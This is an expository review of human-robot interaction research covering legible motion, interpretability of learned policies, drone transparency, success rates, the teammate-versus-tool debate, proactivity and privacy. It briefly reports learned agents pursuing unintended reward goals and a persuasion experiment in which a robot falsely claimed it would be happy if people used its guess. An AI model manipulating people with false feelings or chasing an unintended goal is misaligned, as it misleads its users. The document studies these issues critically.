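| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An owner who has just asked for the blue cup learns little from the curve and may find it slow. Someone who is nearly sure that the robot is reaching for the red cup will still think so after seeing the start of either movement, although the curve will leave them much less certain.

The curve can also mislead someone who is considering other goals. Suppose there is a kettle further to the left, and the guest initially thinks all three objects are equally likely goals. If the curved opening has a likelihood of 0.4 when the robot is going for the kettle, the guest's belief in the blue cup is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05 + 0.4) = 0.40, and the kettle seems most likely. If the direct opening has a likelihood of 0.05 for the kettle, the guest's belief in the blue cup after seeing it is 0.52, so the direct movement is more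 legible as well as more predictable. A designer who wants legible movements therefore has to guess which goals the people in the room have in mind.

Dragan and colleagues tested the distinction online with videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a person, each moving towards one of two objects. They measured predictability by how well each movement matched what people expected when they knew the goal, and legibility by how soon people could correctly identify the goal when they didn't. The results supported the prediction that the two can conflict, as direct movements were more predictable and exaggerated ones more legible. But the viewers only had to watch and choose between two objects. Someone cooking will pay less attention to the arm and has many more objects to consider.

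### Why learned behaviour is hard to read

This method of inferring goals works only if the robot's measure of an efficient path roughly matches the observer's. With a learned policy, the two may differ in ways that nobody intended. Lyons and colleagues give the example of a Pac-Man agent that ignores nearby pellets and moves closer to a hostile ghost. Anyone who assumes that the agent's goal is to eat pellets and avoid ghosts will find this inexplicable, and will probably guess its next move wrong too.

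*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people could predict an agent that chooses its own actions. The agent learned to play *Ms. Pac-Man* from images of the screen and changes in the score, without knowing the rules. The researchers also developed a map that shades each object on the screen according to its influence on the agent's decision. To measure that influence, software removes one object from the image, such as a cherry, and recalculates the agent's estimate of the future reward from the chosen move. If the estimate falls, the object made the move more attractive, and if it rises, the object counted against the move.

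Forty people watched short clips that stopped just before an important turn, and predicted which way the agent would go. Half then saw ordinary screenshots and the other half saw the maps. The screenshot group was right 56.5% of the time and the map group 58.0%, not a significant difference. Walls blocked some of the four directions, so a random guess would have been right more than a quarter of the time. People could predict the agent to some extent, but they were wrong over 40% of the time, even though the game had simple rules and few possible moves.

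The results varied widely between clips. In one clip, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. It went down, as 60% of the people who saw the maps predicted. Of the people who saw screenshots, 75% predicted that it would go left, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. The maps also helped in a second clip, but the screenshots worked better in a third. The maps showed some of the agent's reasons, but they left out the walls and didn't clearly identify the objects. People also had little training in reading them.

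Iyer and colleagues point out that people are tempted to explain the agent's actions in human terms, such as seeking food and avoiding ghosts. This intentional stance often works because the score rewards many of the things a human player would try to do. It fails when the agent has learned some other way to earn reward. The agent may still be pursuing its reward consistently, but the observer's predictions assume a different goal.

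Robots that run on vision-language-action models are harder to predict in one respect, because their surroundings are far more varied than a maze. Many of these models also don't produce a separate plan that an owner could inspect. Xu and colleagues list interpretability, together with safety and reliable interaction, among the five main challenges for such models. A robot that plans with a language model can display its next step in words, but people can't tell from "pick up the cup" which way its elbow will swing.

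### Showing why a drone should change course

People may be able to work with a planner they can't fully predict if they can see the reasons for its planned actions. Lyons and colleagues cite a drone experiment in which compliance doubled when people could see the reason for a change of route. The original study, *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2020), had more mixed results.

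Chien and colleagues recruited 120 students each in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. Each student directed five simulated drones while looking for targets. For one group, software detected when two drones were likely to come too close and offered a detour, which the student could accept by clicking a button but could not preview. Another group received the same offer and saw a red square on the map where the conflict would occur. The remaining students either saw only the marked conflicts or had no help.

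The American and Turkish students accepted an average of 5.47 detours without the red squares and 13.18 with them, more than twice as many. The Taiwanese students accepted 11.25 without the squares and 14.67 with them, an increase of about 30%. The doubling that Lyons and colleagues report therefore applies only to the American and Turkish groups. Chien and colleagues had predicted that Taiwanese students would be more willing to accept authoritative advice without being given a reason, but the groups also differed in their fields of study and may have differed in their experience with computers.

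Trust was also less closely related to acceptance when the red squares showed students the conflict. Without the squares, students who trusted the system more tended to accept more detours (a correlation of 0.30). With them, the correlation fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant. Chien and colleagues compare the unexplained offer to a thermostat with no display, which people have to trust because they can't see the room temperature or the setting. With a normal thermostat, they can check both and predict when the heating will come on.

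This suggests that people rely on trust partly because they lack information. If a kitchen robot showed its owner the spilled water it was about to drive round, the owner could accept the detour without any opinion about the robot's reliability or motives. The red square was a very simple explanation, though, because it showed only the problem that prompted the detour, not the new path or how the planner had chosen it. A detour that resulted from a thousand small influences in a neural network would be much harder to explain with a mark on a map.

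Complying more often was mostly good in this experiment, because the conflict detector was right 90% of the time. Chien and colleagues calculate that accepting every detour would have prevented all the damage from drones coming too close to each other, but caused a few unnecessary trips. They don't report whether the red squares helped people reject the false alarms. Students who had both the squares and the planner had the least damage from drones coming too close, but more damage from hazard areas on the map than students who had only the planner. The squares may have drawn their attention away from the hazard areas.

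### Predicting whether a robot will succeed

Robot developers usually publish a success rate, such as 8 successful attempts out of 10. This rate lets people predict whether a robot will finish a job, but not how it will move.

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied how non-experts use such figures. A robot foundation model is a general-purpose model that can control a robot on many tasks, such as a vision-language-action model. The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who didn't finish or repeatedly failed checks on whether they had read the information. Participants saw 16 tasks from published robot evaluations, such as moving a banana from the stove to the sink. Before each video, they received some combination of four pieces of information, or none:

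- the robot's estimated success rate on the task
- a description of how it was likely to fail
- its past success rate on a similar task
- a description of how it had failed on that task

People were more comfortable with a robot that had a higher success rate, as experts would hope. The share of people who found each kind of information useful ranged from 63% for the likely failure to 84% for the success rate on a similar task. But only the estimated success rate made people's predictions more accurate, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time.

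This is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who predicted success every time would have been right about 66% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, and the researchers chose successful or failed videos at random in proportion to each task's real success rate. The comparison is rough because participants never directly predicted an outcome. Sheidlower and colleagues counted them as predicting success if they agreed that they were confident in the robot, so a cautious person who answered "neutral" counted as predicting failure. Even so, the study provides little evidence that people used the figures to predict well.

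The "estimates" were also unusually accurate, because the researchers presented the robots' real success rates as the robots' own predictions. A robot in a new kitchen would have to estimate its chances on a task nobody had tested. Participants disagreed about whether to believe such estimates. Some preferred them because they concerned the exact task, while others wanted results from real attempts. Nineteen people said results from a similar task are useful only if the tasks are similar enough.

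Descriptions of failures didn't make people more comfortable, but their main use may be to help people prepare. An owner who knows only that a robot has an 80% chance of putting a vase on a shelf can't tell whether it will fail by stopping halfway or by dropping the vase. Someone who knows that it tends to drop things can stand ready to catch the vase. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 14 people watched a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby, and one worried about a can falling on their ceramic tile floor. Other participants in the two studies asked how fast the robot worked and how much space it needed, which people can't learn from a success rate either.

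### Signalling intent by moving

A robot can also use its movements to tell people what it is about to do. Lyons and colleagues cite research in which a robot's failure to signal its intent delayed object handovers. In *Visual Proactivity*, Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot could use its movements to persuade people to change their destination.

Thirty participants walked towards one of four places to meet IVO, a wheeled robot with a humanoid upper body. They did this 12 times, four times with each of three robot behaviours. The reactive robot headed for where the person was, and the anticipatory robot for where its software predicted they would be within the next 2.5 seconds. The proactive robot also took into account which meeting place was closest to itself, and aimed for a mixture of the two:

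target = γ × nearest goal + (1 − γ) × predicted goal

The value of γ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the directions the person and the robot are heading. When γ is close to 1, the robot drives almost straight to its preferred place, and when γ is close to 0, the robot goes along with the person's choice.

In 54% of the trials that Bo and colleagues analysed for the two middle places, participants first headed for an outer place and then, without a spoken prompt, switched to the one the robot was approaching. In 30% the robot changed course instead, and in 16% it slowed down and asked the person to choose. Participants rated the proactive robot higher than the reactive one for fluency, for doing the right thing at the right time and for proposing good solutions.

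There was no statistically significant difference between the behaviours on half of the 14 questions about how well the robot performed, or on most of the seven questions used to test which behaviour people preferred. Trials with the proactive robot took 8.3 seconds longer on average, although people didn't rate its speed as less appropriate. The longer trials make it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that the method improves efficiency.

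Bo and colleagues also conclude that people understood the proactive robot's detour as deliberate, because participants were no more likely to say that this robot was heading for the wrong place. But a study of 30 people can easily miss a modest difference, and some participants may not have noticed the detour. Better evidence is that participants rated the proactive robot significantly higher than both of the others on whether it influenced their decisions. One participant said that they first thought the robot was going to the wrong place, then realised that it was guiding them.

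That participant's experience resembles the curved reach for the blue cup, which is surprising at first but more informative. However, mixing two goals may not be the best way to make a robot's movement informative. When γ is around 0.5, the robot aims at a point between its preferred place and the person's, so its movement fits both goals about equally well. By Dragan and colleagues' reasoning, the robot would be more legible if it exaggerated its movement towards the place it preferred. Bo and colleagues didn't test this, or a robot that said at the start where it was going.

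### A legal duty to communicate plans

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine to communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, including "what it is going to do and why". The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to its corrected text.

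The requirement closely matches two of the pilots' questions, but it has gaps. It protects operators, a term that covers people who install, run, clean or repair a machine. It doesn't clearly cover a visitor walking past a warehouse robot, who needs just as much to know where it is going. The Regulation also leaves many household appliances to other EU laws, so it may not apply to a kitchen robot. Finally, the term "self-evolving" fits a robot that keeps learning at work better than one whose policy was fixed at the factory, though both may be equally hard to predict.

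It will usually be easier to show what a robot is doing than why. A planner can display its route, as a moving map does for pilots, but the Pac-Man experiment shows how hard it is to extract a useful reason from a learned policy. A manufacturer could have a language model explain every movement fluently, but if the explanation didn't reflect what controlled the arm, people might predict the robot less accurately than they would without it.

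Too many accurate messages could also cause problems. Woods and Sarter warned that badly designed cockpit alerts can go off too often or distract the crew from something more serious. They recommended telling pilots when the automation is having difficulty or nearing its limits, rather than every time it acts. By the same reasoning, a robot that carries parts across a workshop all day needn't announce each trip, but it should signal clearly before it leaves its usual route and reverses towards someone's workbench.

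## Is an intelligent robot a teammate or a tool?

Researchers disagree about whether an intelligent robot should be called a "teammate". A workshop robot that warns people before it reverses towards their bench does what a considerate colleague would do, but a lorry that beeps as it reverses does much the same, and people don't call the lorry a colleague. The choice of word affects what people expect from the robot and which human abilities engineers try to reproduce in it.

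### Six impressions and five requirements

Wynne and Lyons (2018), in *An integrative model of autonomous agent teammate-likeness*, proposed six factors that lead people to see a machine as a teammate and not just a tool. All six are impressions, so a robot can create them without having the abilities they suggest. Lyons and colleagues later listed five things that a human-autonomy team needs, where people and at least one autonomous machine have different roles and depend on each other to reach a shared goal. For a robot that brings parts to a mechanic, the two lists overlap roughly as follows.

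| Factor in seeming like a teammate | What the mechanic might notice | Nearest requirement for a team |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | It changes the order of its deliveries when a part is missing | Agency |
| Benevolence | It carries the heaviest parts to spare the mechanic's back | Intent |
| Interdependence | Neither can finish the gearbox alone | Interdependence |
| Communication richness | It talks, points and responds to tone of voice | Communication |
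| Synchrony | It arrives just as the mechanic needs the next part | Shared mental models |
| Team focus | It leaves its own job when the mechanic falls behind | Intent |

Shared mental models are matching ideas about the task, the equipment and what each member can do. If the robot's plan for the gearbox matches the mechanic's, it can bring the next part before the mechanic asks. They don't need to tell each other everything. Lyons and colleagues cite research on human teams in which the best performers conveyed their general intentions well, which kept them from overloading each other with detail.

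### Who calls a machine a teammate?

Lyons and colleagues describe a survey that asked workers about a technology they had used and considered intelligent. About a third said it was a teammate, not a tool. All six factors featured prominently in the workers' explanations. So did "humanness", although the researchers couldn't tell whether this was a separate quality or a general word for some of the six.

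Participants discussed only technology that already seemed intelligent to them, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of workers regard their machines as teammates. HR Reporter's *AI as 'teammate'?* covers a later survey by Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, in which 90% of 2,500 knowledge workers viewed AI as a coworker. The two figures don't show that the share has risen, because Upwork asked a different population about different technology and has a commercial interest in how companies use AI.

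In a follow-up to the first survey, participants read invented descriptions of technology that rated high or low on the six factors. Interdependence, rich communication and team focus were each separately related to how committed people felt to the technology. Agency was not among these factors, although Lyons and colleagues call it perhaps the most important difference between autonomy and automation. A robot's freedom to act may qualify it to be a teammate without making people want to work with it.

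*Can Machine Learning be a Good Teammate?* (Blaha and Morris, 2023) draws on ratings by more than 1,100 users of commercial smart technology. These users wanted a machine teammate to be reliable, competent and communicative, to do its own tasks, and to help when someone was overloaded. They also wanted it to build human-like relationships with them, which is harder to justify on practical grounds.

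The label "teammate" or "tool" can change how people behave. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* describes an experiment by Walliser and other researchers in which participants worked with a person or an autonomous system, which they either collaborated with as a teammate or directed like a tool. Participants in the teammate condition sent more messages about the task, and sent as many to the machine as to the human. But they sent acknowledgements and messages about performance only to the human. People may therefore accept a machine as a teammate for a job but leave out much of what they would normally say to a colleague.

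### A synthetic member of a drone crew

Before language models were good enough for this kind of work, researchers tested a synthetic crew member in a drone simulator. Each crew had a pilot, a navigator and a sensor operator. Some crews had three novices, others included an expert working with the researchers, and in the rest, a program built on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, filled one of the roles.

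The crews with the program performed as well as the novice crews, and both did worse than the crews with an expert. However, the mixed crews volunteered less information, which was a significant weakness because a good crew member in this simulation tells the others what they need to know before they ask. Another study with the same simulator found that mixed crews processed targets more slowly and that their synthetic members were slower to respond to changes.

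Lyons and colleagues conclude that teams with autonomous members may have trouble communicating and may slow down when something unforeseen happens. The program's human teammates may also have contributed to these problems. If people rarely acknowledge a machine's messages, as in Walliser's experiment, they may also be less likely to offer it information. A count for the whole crew can't show which members shared less.

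These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Robots that use language models can take spoken suggestions, explain what they are doing and argue for a different plan. But even these robots can volunteer useful information only if they have some idea of what their partners are trying to do.

### Working out what a partner wants

The guest who watched the arm curve towards the blue cup reasoned from a movement to a goal, and robots can reason about people in the same way. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from someone's actions to a reward function that would make those actions sensible. A common version assumes that people usually choose the better action but sometimes don't:

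P(a | s, R) ∝ e^(Q(s, a; R))

Here *R* is a possible reward function, and *Q* is the total reward, measured by *R*, that the person can expect if they take action *a* in situation *s*. Bayes' rule then turns each observed action into evidence about *R*.

Suppose a robot is watching someone clear a table. They can carry the plates in a stack, which is quicker, or one at a time, which is safer. If they care most about speed, a stack is worth 3 and a single plate 1, so they will carry a single plate about 12% of the time. If they care most about the plates, a stack is worth 1 and a single plate 2, so they will carry a single plate about 73% of the time. A robot that starts out undecided will be 86% sure the person is being careful after it sees them carry a single plate, and 97% sure after a second.

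Suppose a taxi then arrives and the person starts stacking plates. A robot that treats their priorities as fixed will still very slightly favour "careful" after three stacks, and will switch only after the fourth. Lyons and colleagues criticise most work on inverse reinforcement learning for making this assumption, and for analysing a person's actions only after the task is over. They describe a newer algorithm that tracks changing preferences as the person acts.

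Another difficulty is that the robot needs a list of possible goals to compare, and a kitchen has too many for anyone to write down. A language model can suggest plausible ones as the work goes on. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for a sweet, healthy breakfast and then fetches oats and fruit. The robot's language model proposes fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait, scores each against what the person has said and done, and revises the list after every action.

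If the robot is still unsure, it can ask whether the person wants something warm or chilled. It asks when its uncertainty is greater than the cost of interrupting:

−Σ p(g) log p(g) > C × log n

The left side is the entropy of the robot's beliefs about the goal, *g*, which is highest when all *n* possible goals seem equally likely. *C* measures how disruptive an interruption would be. It is highest just after the robot has asked a question, then falls. With two equally likely breakfasts, the robot asks as soon as *C* drops below 1. If it is 90% sure the person wants oatmeal, it waits until *C* drops below 0.47, by which time the person may have shown their choice by reaching for a saucepan.

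In cooking tasks, mostly simulated, this method made significantly fewer mistakes than the alternatives, which included using only the person's words or only their actions. But Ghose and colleagues assume that the robot and the person take turns, which people rarely do when cooking, and that the robot can see every action.

### Five people and a hidden goal

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues' pilot study, *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (August 2026), tested whether inferring a partner's goal helps when a robot works with real people. Participants worked with a robot arm to build a small structure from nine coloured pieces. Each partner had a picture of the finished structure as seen from their own side, and neither could see the other's.

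A language model predicted what the person would do for each picture they might have, then compared the predictions with their actual moves. The robot used the resulting probability for each picture to plan and to talk with its partner. A separate program checked every proposed move against fixed rules, for example that a piece can't float in the air. Participants also worked with a version of this robot that didn't estimate their goal, and with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

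| Robot's method | Participants who finished | Average steps | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5 of 5 | 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 5 of 5 | 6.4 | 81.1 |
| Trained policy | 1 of 5 | 10.2 | 57.1 |

Only five people took part, all graduate students aged 25 to 30. Their average trust score before working with any of the robots was 68.6.

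The value of goal inference is better measured by comparing the two language-model robots, which differed only in whether they used an estimate of the person's goal. Goal inference saved 1.2 steps on average, or six steps across all five participants, and a single participant could account for that. The difference in trust, 3.8 points, is also small. The gap between 5.2 and 10.2 steps is not a fair measure because the trained policy's inputs didn't include anything the person said. Four of the five participants also gave up on the policy out of frustration, after between 8 and 14 steps, so 10.2 is not the number of steps it takes to finish.

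Simulations by Mangalindan and colleagues help explain why the trained policy was so frustrating. Two policies trained this way succeeded together every time, in five steps, but a trained policy paired with a language model failed all ten attempts. The trained policies had probably learned behaviors that worked only with each other. Two language models succeeded in 60% of attempts, but the human study used a small model chosen for speed and low cost, so these results don't show the limits of the approach.

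In Lyons and colleagues' terms, the trained policy had agency and depended on its partner, but the two had no shared mental model. An engineer who tested the policy only with a copy of itself would have missed this and thought it was a perfect teammate.

### The case against partnership

A robot that correctly guesses a person's goal may still not be that person's partner. Robbins, Evans and Bryson (2023) argue in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* that collaboration assumes two parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or responsibility. A machine may have considerable freedom in how it pursues its goals, but at least one human always chooses those goals, and that person's interests may differ from those of the people who work with the machine.

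They apply this argument to workplaces. An employer will probably own and operate most people's AI "co-workers", which makes them an extension of capital rather than labour. Suppose the robot that brings a mechanic parts also records how long the mechanic pauses between jobs. The other mechanics would regard a human colleague who passed this on to the manager as an informer. Calling the robot a "teammate" encourages the mechanic to expect a colleague's loyalty from a machine the employer controls.

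Humans may not always choose a robot's goals, since training can produce a goal that nobody intended, as it did with the agent that learned to run to the right. But this doesn't strengthen the case for partnership, because a mechanic has even less reason to rely on a robot's loyalty if its goal arose by accident.

Another argument is that partners must be able to make commitments to each other. A colleague who promises to hold a ladder and wanders off has betrayed the person on it, but a clamp that slips has only failed, because it can't make a commitment. Partners also owe each other some regard beyond their usefulness. This seems to require that each has experiences and interests of their own and can be treated as more than a means. A robot without these can still process information about a shared goal and adjust to a person's actions, but that is partnership only in a weak sense. The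 mechanic's feeling of working with a friend doesn't make the robot a full partner, because a partnership depends on both sides.

*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* argues that even an imbalance of vulnerability between partners is usually enough to undermine trust. If the robot drops an engine block, the mechanic may lose a foot, while the robot has nothing to lose.

In *What Sort of Robots Do We Want to Interact With?*, Hildt (2021) objects to how researchers argue for human-like robots. These researchers observe that people interact with robots somewhat as they do with other people, and conclude that engineers should increase the resemblance. Hildt calls this inference the "robotistic fallacy". For example, people respond to flattery, but it doesn't follow that a workshop robot should flatter the mechanic. Supporters could reply that human-like interaction is easier and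 helps people accept robots, but Hildt considers these claims essentially unproven.

Hildt describes an experiment in which robots tried to persuade people to adopt their guess at the number of jelly beans. In one appeal, the robot said it would be happy if the person used its guess. It would not have been, and Hildt points out that the people who built and deployed the robot were doing the persuading. She also cites evidence that people feel less in control of an outcome when they share control with a robot, much as they do with another person. If so, a robot that seems more like a partner may leave its user feeling less responsible for what happens.

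Another worry is what people lose when a robot is too capable. Sendhoff and Wersing (2020), in *Cooperative Intelligence*, argue for keeping people in the loop instead of aiming for autonomous systems, so that people retain their skills, share experiences and keep their self-esteem. A mechanic whose robot diagnoses every fault may repair more cars but gradually forget how to diagnose one. Sendhoff and Wersing still want people and machines to cooperate, with joint goals, shared intentions and even empathy.

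### Dogs and other unequal partners

In *Tools or Teammates?*, McCarthy (2023) asked other researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, whether an intelligent robot is a teammate or a tool. Nancy Cooke replied that a machine can be a teammate in the sense used in team research, where members have different roles and responsibilities, depend on each other and work towards a common goal. She suggested thinking of machine teammates as "members of another species". A search-and-rescue dog can't plan the search or be held responsible for it, but it finds people its handler would miss, and handlers work with it as a partner.

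The comparison with dogs answers the objection that teammates must have similar status. Nobody expects a dog to have a human's moral responsibility, so a team can include members of very unequal standing as long as someone else takes responsibility for those who can't. The comparison works less well against the other objections. A dog can suffer and has some interests of its own, so its handler can treat it as more than equipment. An employer may own either a dog or a robot, but a robot, unlike a dog, can send the employer a record of its human partner's breaks.

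Mica Endsley, who took part in a study of human-AI teaming for the US National Academies, gave two further reasons for the team model: it draws attention to how members support each other, and people need to coordinate more with technology as it becomes more capable. She conceded that very little AI acted like a teammate at the time, and that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman firmly opposes the model and sees AI only as a tool. Wei Xu added that a teammate needn't be a leader, so the model doesn't require anyone to give up control. This partly answers Sendhoff and Wersing, although a person can keep formal control and still lose the skill to use it.

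People may also be able to treat a robot as a partner without treating it as human. Bielefeld University's *How social should AI be* (2024) describes the philosopher Johanna Seibt's idea of "sociomorphing", in which people give a machine cooperative characteristics but not necessarily human ones. A mechanic who holds out a hand for a robot to pass the next spanner relies on its cooperation without assuming that it enjoys the work. This weakens Hildt's general objection to the teammate model, but not the objection to robots that talk about their happiness.

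Much of the disagreement comes from using "teammate" for both a role in a task and a relationship between people who owe each other something. An intelligent robot can fill the role, and the hidden-goals pilot shows how badly the work can go when the robot does so poorly. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a robot can take part in the relationship. Lyons took a middle position in the same discussion. He thought machines can be teammates of a different kind from humans, and that many are tools that may at times be teammate-like.

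Other researchers would drop the choice between teammate and tool. *"Collaborating" with AI* proposes seeing AI as a "counterpart" in a wider system of work, alongside the older views of technology as a tool or a medium. A participant quoted in *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a study of conversational AI and knowledge workers, said that the system adapts to what people want but "is not really any one thing". The same may be true of a robot that sometimes takes orders and sometimes suggests a better plan.

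### Design advice that works for either label

Michael Rayo told McCarthy that both labels are risky. "Teammate" can suggest a human, while "tool" can hide how a machine's conclusions affect its users' thinking. Rayo would start from the work that people and machines do together, and require the machine to be observable, predictable and directable. A supporter of either label could accept this, because the mechanic needs to see where the robot is going and be able to redirect it in both cases.

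*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* quotes guidelines for directing a machine. Under these guidelines, people should remain in command and be able to take partial or full manual control. They should also be able to redirect the machine when the situation changes or when they know something it can't take into account. A robot doesn't save much work if someone constantly steers it, but having the option to intervene takes little effort if people seldom need it.

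A robot should take particular care when handing a task back to a person. If it has trouble fitting a bearing, the mechanic may not be ready to take over, since the point of giving the robot the job was to let the mechanic do something else. Before letting go, the robot should allow enough time, explain the problem and check that someone is available. If nobody is, it may be safer to raise the alarm and switch to something it can do, such as holding the part still.

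People also need an accurate idea of what the robot can do. Stephen Gilbert, who found neither label very helpful, compared explaining this to introducing an uncle who has had a stroke. If others know that he understands them but sometimes can't find his words, they will adjust. A robot's owner could likewise learn that it recognises tools well but often misjudges weight, and would need to know if a software update changed this. The introduction should also cover who sets the robot's goals and who receives its data, for the reasons Robbins and colleagues give.

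Inferring people's goals is also useful whether the robot is called a teammate or a tool, provided that the robot shows its guess and lets people correct it. A navigation app does something similar when it suggests the way home at six o'clock, and few people think of it as a colleague. Advice to give a robot a name, a face or expressions of feeling, by contrast, depends on wanting the robot to seem like a teammate. Blaha and Morris's respondents might welcome these features, but they don't help the mechanic predict or stop the robot.

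## When should a robot take the initiative or decline an instruction?

A robot that has guessed what someone wants can wait for them to ask, offer to help, or go ahead. Acting or offering help without being asked is called proactivity. It spares people from giving constant instructions, but the robot will sometimes do something nobody wanted. A robot can also refuse an instruction that it judges to be a mistake.

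### A pan on the hob

Suppose a household robot notices a pan of soup on a lit hob while its owner is on the phone in the next room. Engineers could have it respond in several ways:

- It waits for commands, and turns off the hob only if the owner says so.
- It suggests: it tells the owner that the soup is boiling and offers to turn off the hob.
- It acts unless stopped: it announces that it will turn off the hob in 30 seconds, which gives the owner time to object.
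- It acts and reports: it turns off the hob and then tells the owner.
- It declines: the owner tells it to turn the hob back on, and it refuses because the pan has boiled dry.

The first four are levels of increasing initiative. A robot at any of these levels could also decline an instruction. For example, a robot that never acts unprompted might still refuse to heat an empty pan.

The best rung depends on the probability *p* that the owner has forgotten the soup. Suppose a forgotten pan does 100 points of harm if nobody deals with it, turning off the hob while the owner is still cooking does 10, and interrupting the phone call does 1. Suppose also that the owner misses one message in ten.

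| What the robot does | Expected cost | Best when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 100*p* | below 1.1% |
| Suggests | 1 + 10*p* | 1.1% to 9.1% |
| Acts unless stopped | 1 + (1 − *p*) | 9.1% to 89% |
| Acts and reports | 10(1 − *p*) | above 89% |

A suggestion fails only if the owner has forgotten the pan and misses the message. A warning followed by action spoils the dinner only if the owner is still cooking and misses the warning. If the owner has gone out and can't hear messages, the robot should turn off the hob once *p* passes 9.1%. So the robot should use different rungs at different times.

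An instruction changes the calculation. If the owner calls out "leave it on", they clearly haven't forgotten the pan, so *p* falls almost to zero. The robot has a reason to object only if it knows something the owner doesn't, for example that the soup has boiled away.

People don't necessarily want a robot that only does what it is told. For *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture*, Gonzalez, Guo and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 20 people trained in design or architecture, and had 12 people do tasks with a robotic wall that can bend itself into shelves. Participants wanted to feel in control of their surroundings, but they also expected the wall to infer things they had never said. A robot can't fully satisfy both wishes, because whenever it acts on an inference, it makes a decision for the person.

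People also disagree about what they want a robot to do. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026), ten participants looked at 1,800 scenes and chose the robot actions they preferred from five acceptable ones, and their choices varied substantially. Information about a participant, such as their personality or trust in robots, helped AI models predict that person's choices. One model's score rose from 65.6 to 74.8 out of 100, but the researchers reported whichever type of information worked best for each participant and model, which probably exaggerates the gain. They also picked the ten participants from a group of 20 because their questionnaire answers differed most, so the general public may disagree less.

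### A robot in an escape room

*When May I Help You?* (Vitry, Maeder and colleagues, 2026) compared a proactive robot with a reactive one in an escape room, where pairs of people had to solve four puzzles to find a computer password. The robot, a child-sized humanoid called NICO, ran on a language model and could look up facts about the room but didn't know the solutions. The reactive version passed on scheduled hints but otherwise spoke only when someone said its name. The proactive version responded to everything anyone said, and if nobody had interacted with it for 90 seconds, it asked how the pair were getting on and whether it could help.

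The researchers analysed data from 56 people, with 14 pairs in each condition. The proactive robot averaged 98 interactions and the reactive robot 29. Overall, neither people's ratings of the robot nor their performance differed significantly between the two versions. Thirteen of the 14 pairs with the reactive robot finished, compared with ten of the 14 with the proactive one. Vitry and colleagues call this a non-significant trend (p = 0.077), but that figure matches a test that counts every pair twice, once for each member. Counting each pair once gives a p-value of about 0.33, so the difference could easily be chance.

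Differences appeared when the researchers grouped people by experience and personality. In the third puzzle, pairs had to identify several robots around the room by name. People with experience of robots solved it in 247 seconds on average with the proactive version and 599 seconds with the reactive one. The researchers suggest that these people tried to manage without help, and that a robot that joined in anyway could confirm what they already partly knew.

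The same people rated the proactive robot as less intelligent than the reactive version (2.95 compared with 3.70 on a five-point scale). They also reported more discomfort with it (3.52 compared with 2.13), but this difference was significant only under a statistical test that assumes the two groups' ratings were equally spread out, which they were not. Newcomers to robots, by contrast, rated the proactive robot as more competent (7.67 compared with 5.19) and felt less discomfort with it (2.59 compared with 3.44).

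Vitry and colleagues conclude that people prefer a robot that makes up for what they lack: people who feel at ease want one that waits for questions, while those who don't welcome one that takes the lead. In line with this, introverts rated the proactive robot as more competent than the reactive one, but extroverts found the reactive one more likeable. Zhang and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that extroverts may prefer more proactive help and introverts quieter support.

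This evidence is weak. Only eight of the newcomers met the proactive robot. The researchers compared eight subgroups on about a dozen measures, so around five results would probably look significant by chance. They report 18 significant results, which suggests that some of the effects are real but doesn't show which ones. Two people who solve a puzzle together share one solving time, so the subgroups contain less independent information than their size suggests.

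The experiment also tested only one rather crude kind of initiative, in which the robot responded to every remark in the room. People with experience of language models were slower on the first two puzzles with the proactive robot, and the researchers suspect that it got in the way by picking up conversation between the humans. A robot that spoke only when it had noticed something useful might have done better.

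### Asking before sharing

Taking the initiative can also mean passing on information. If the kitchen robot tells the owner's daughter about the forgotten pan, it may prevent a fire, but the owner may feel betrayed.

In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025) showed 200 people online four videos about a robot that took part in a session between a client and a human coach. The robot, an animated figure on a screen, had access to the client's activity tracker and calendar. During the session, it told the coach that the client had exercised on Friday morning and that a calendar entry for a "date night" might indicate an intimate activity.

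The videos differed in whether the robot told the client beforehand what it had inferred, whether it asked permission to share it, and whether it spoke up in the session without being asked. Participants imagined themselves as the client and rated the robot from 1 to 7.

| Explained its inferences | Asked permission | Spoke unprompted | Respect for privacy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 2.77 | 3.96 |
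| Yes | No | No | 2.94 | 4.10 |
| No | Yes | No | 4.17 | 4.46 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.75 | 4.81 |

Asking for permission mattered most. Averaged over the videos, it raised trust by about 0.6 points and the privacy rating by 1.6. When the robot asked, the client always agreed to share everything, so the coach heard the same embarrassing details either way. Participants apparently cared that the client had a choice.

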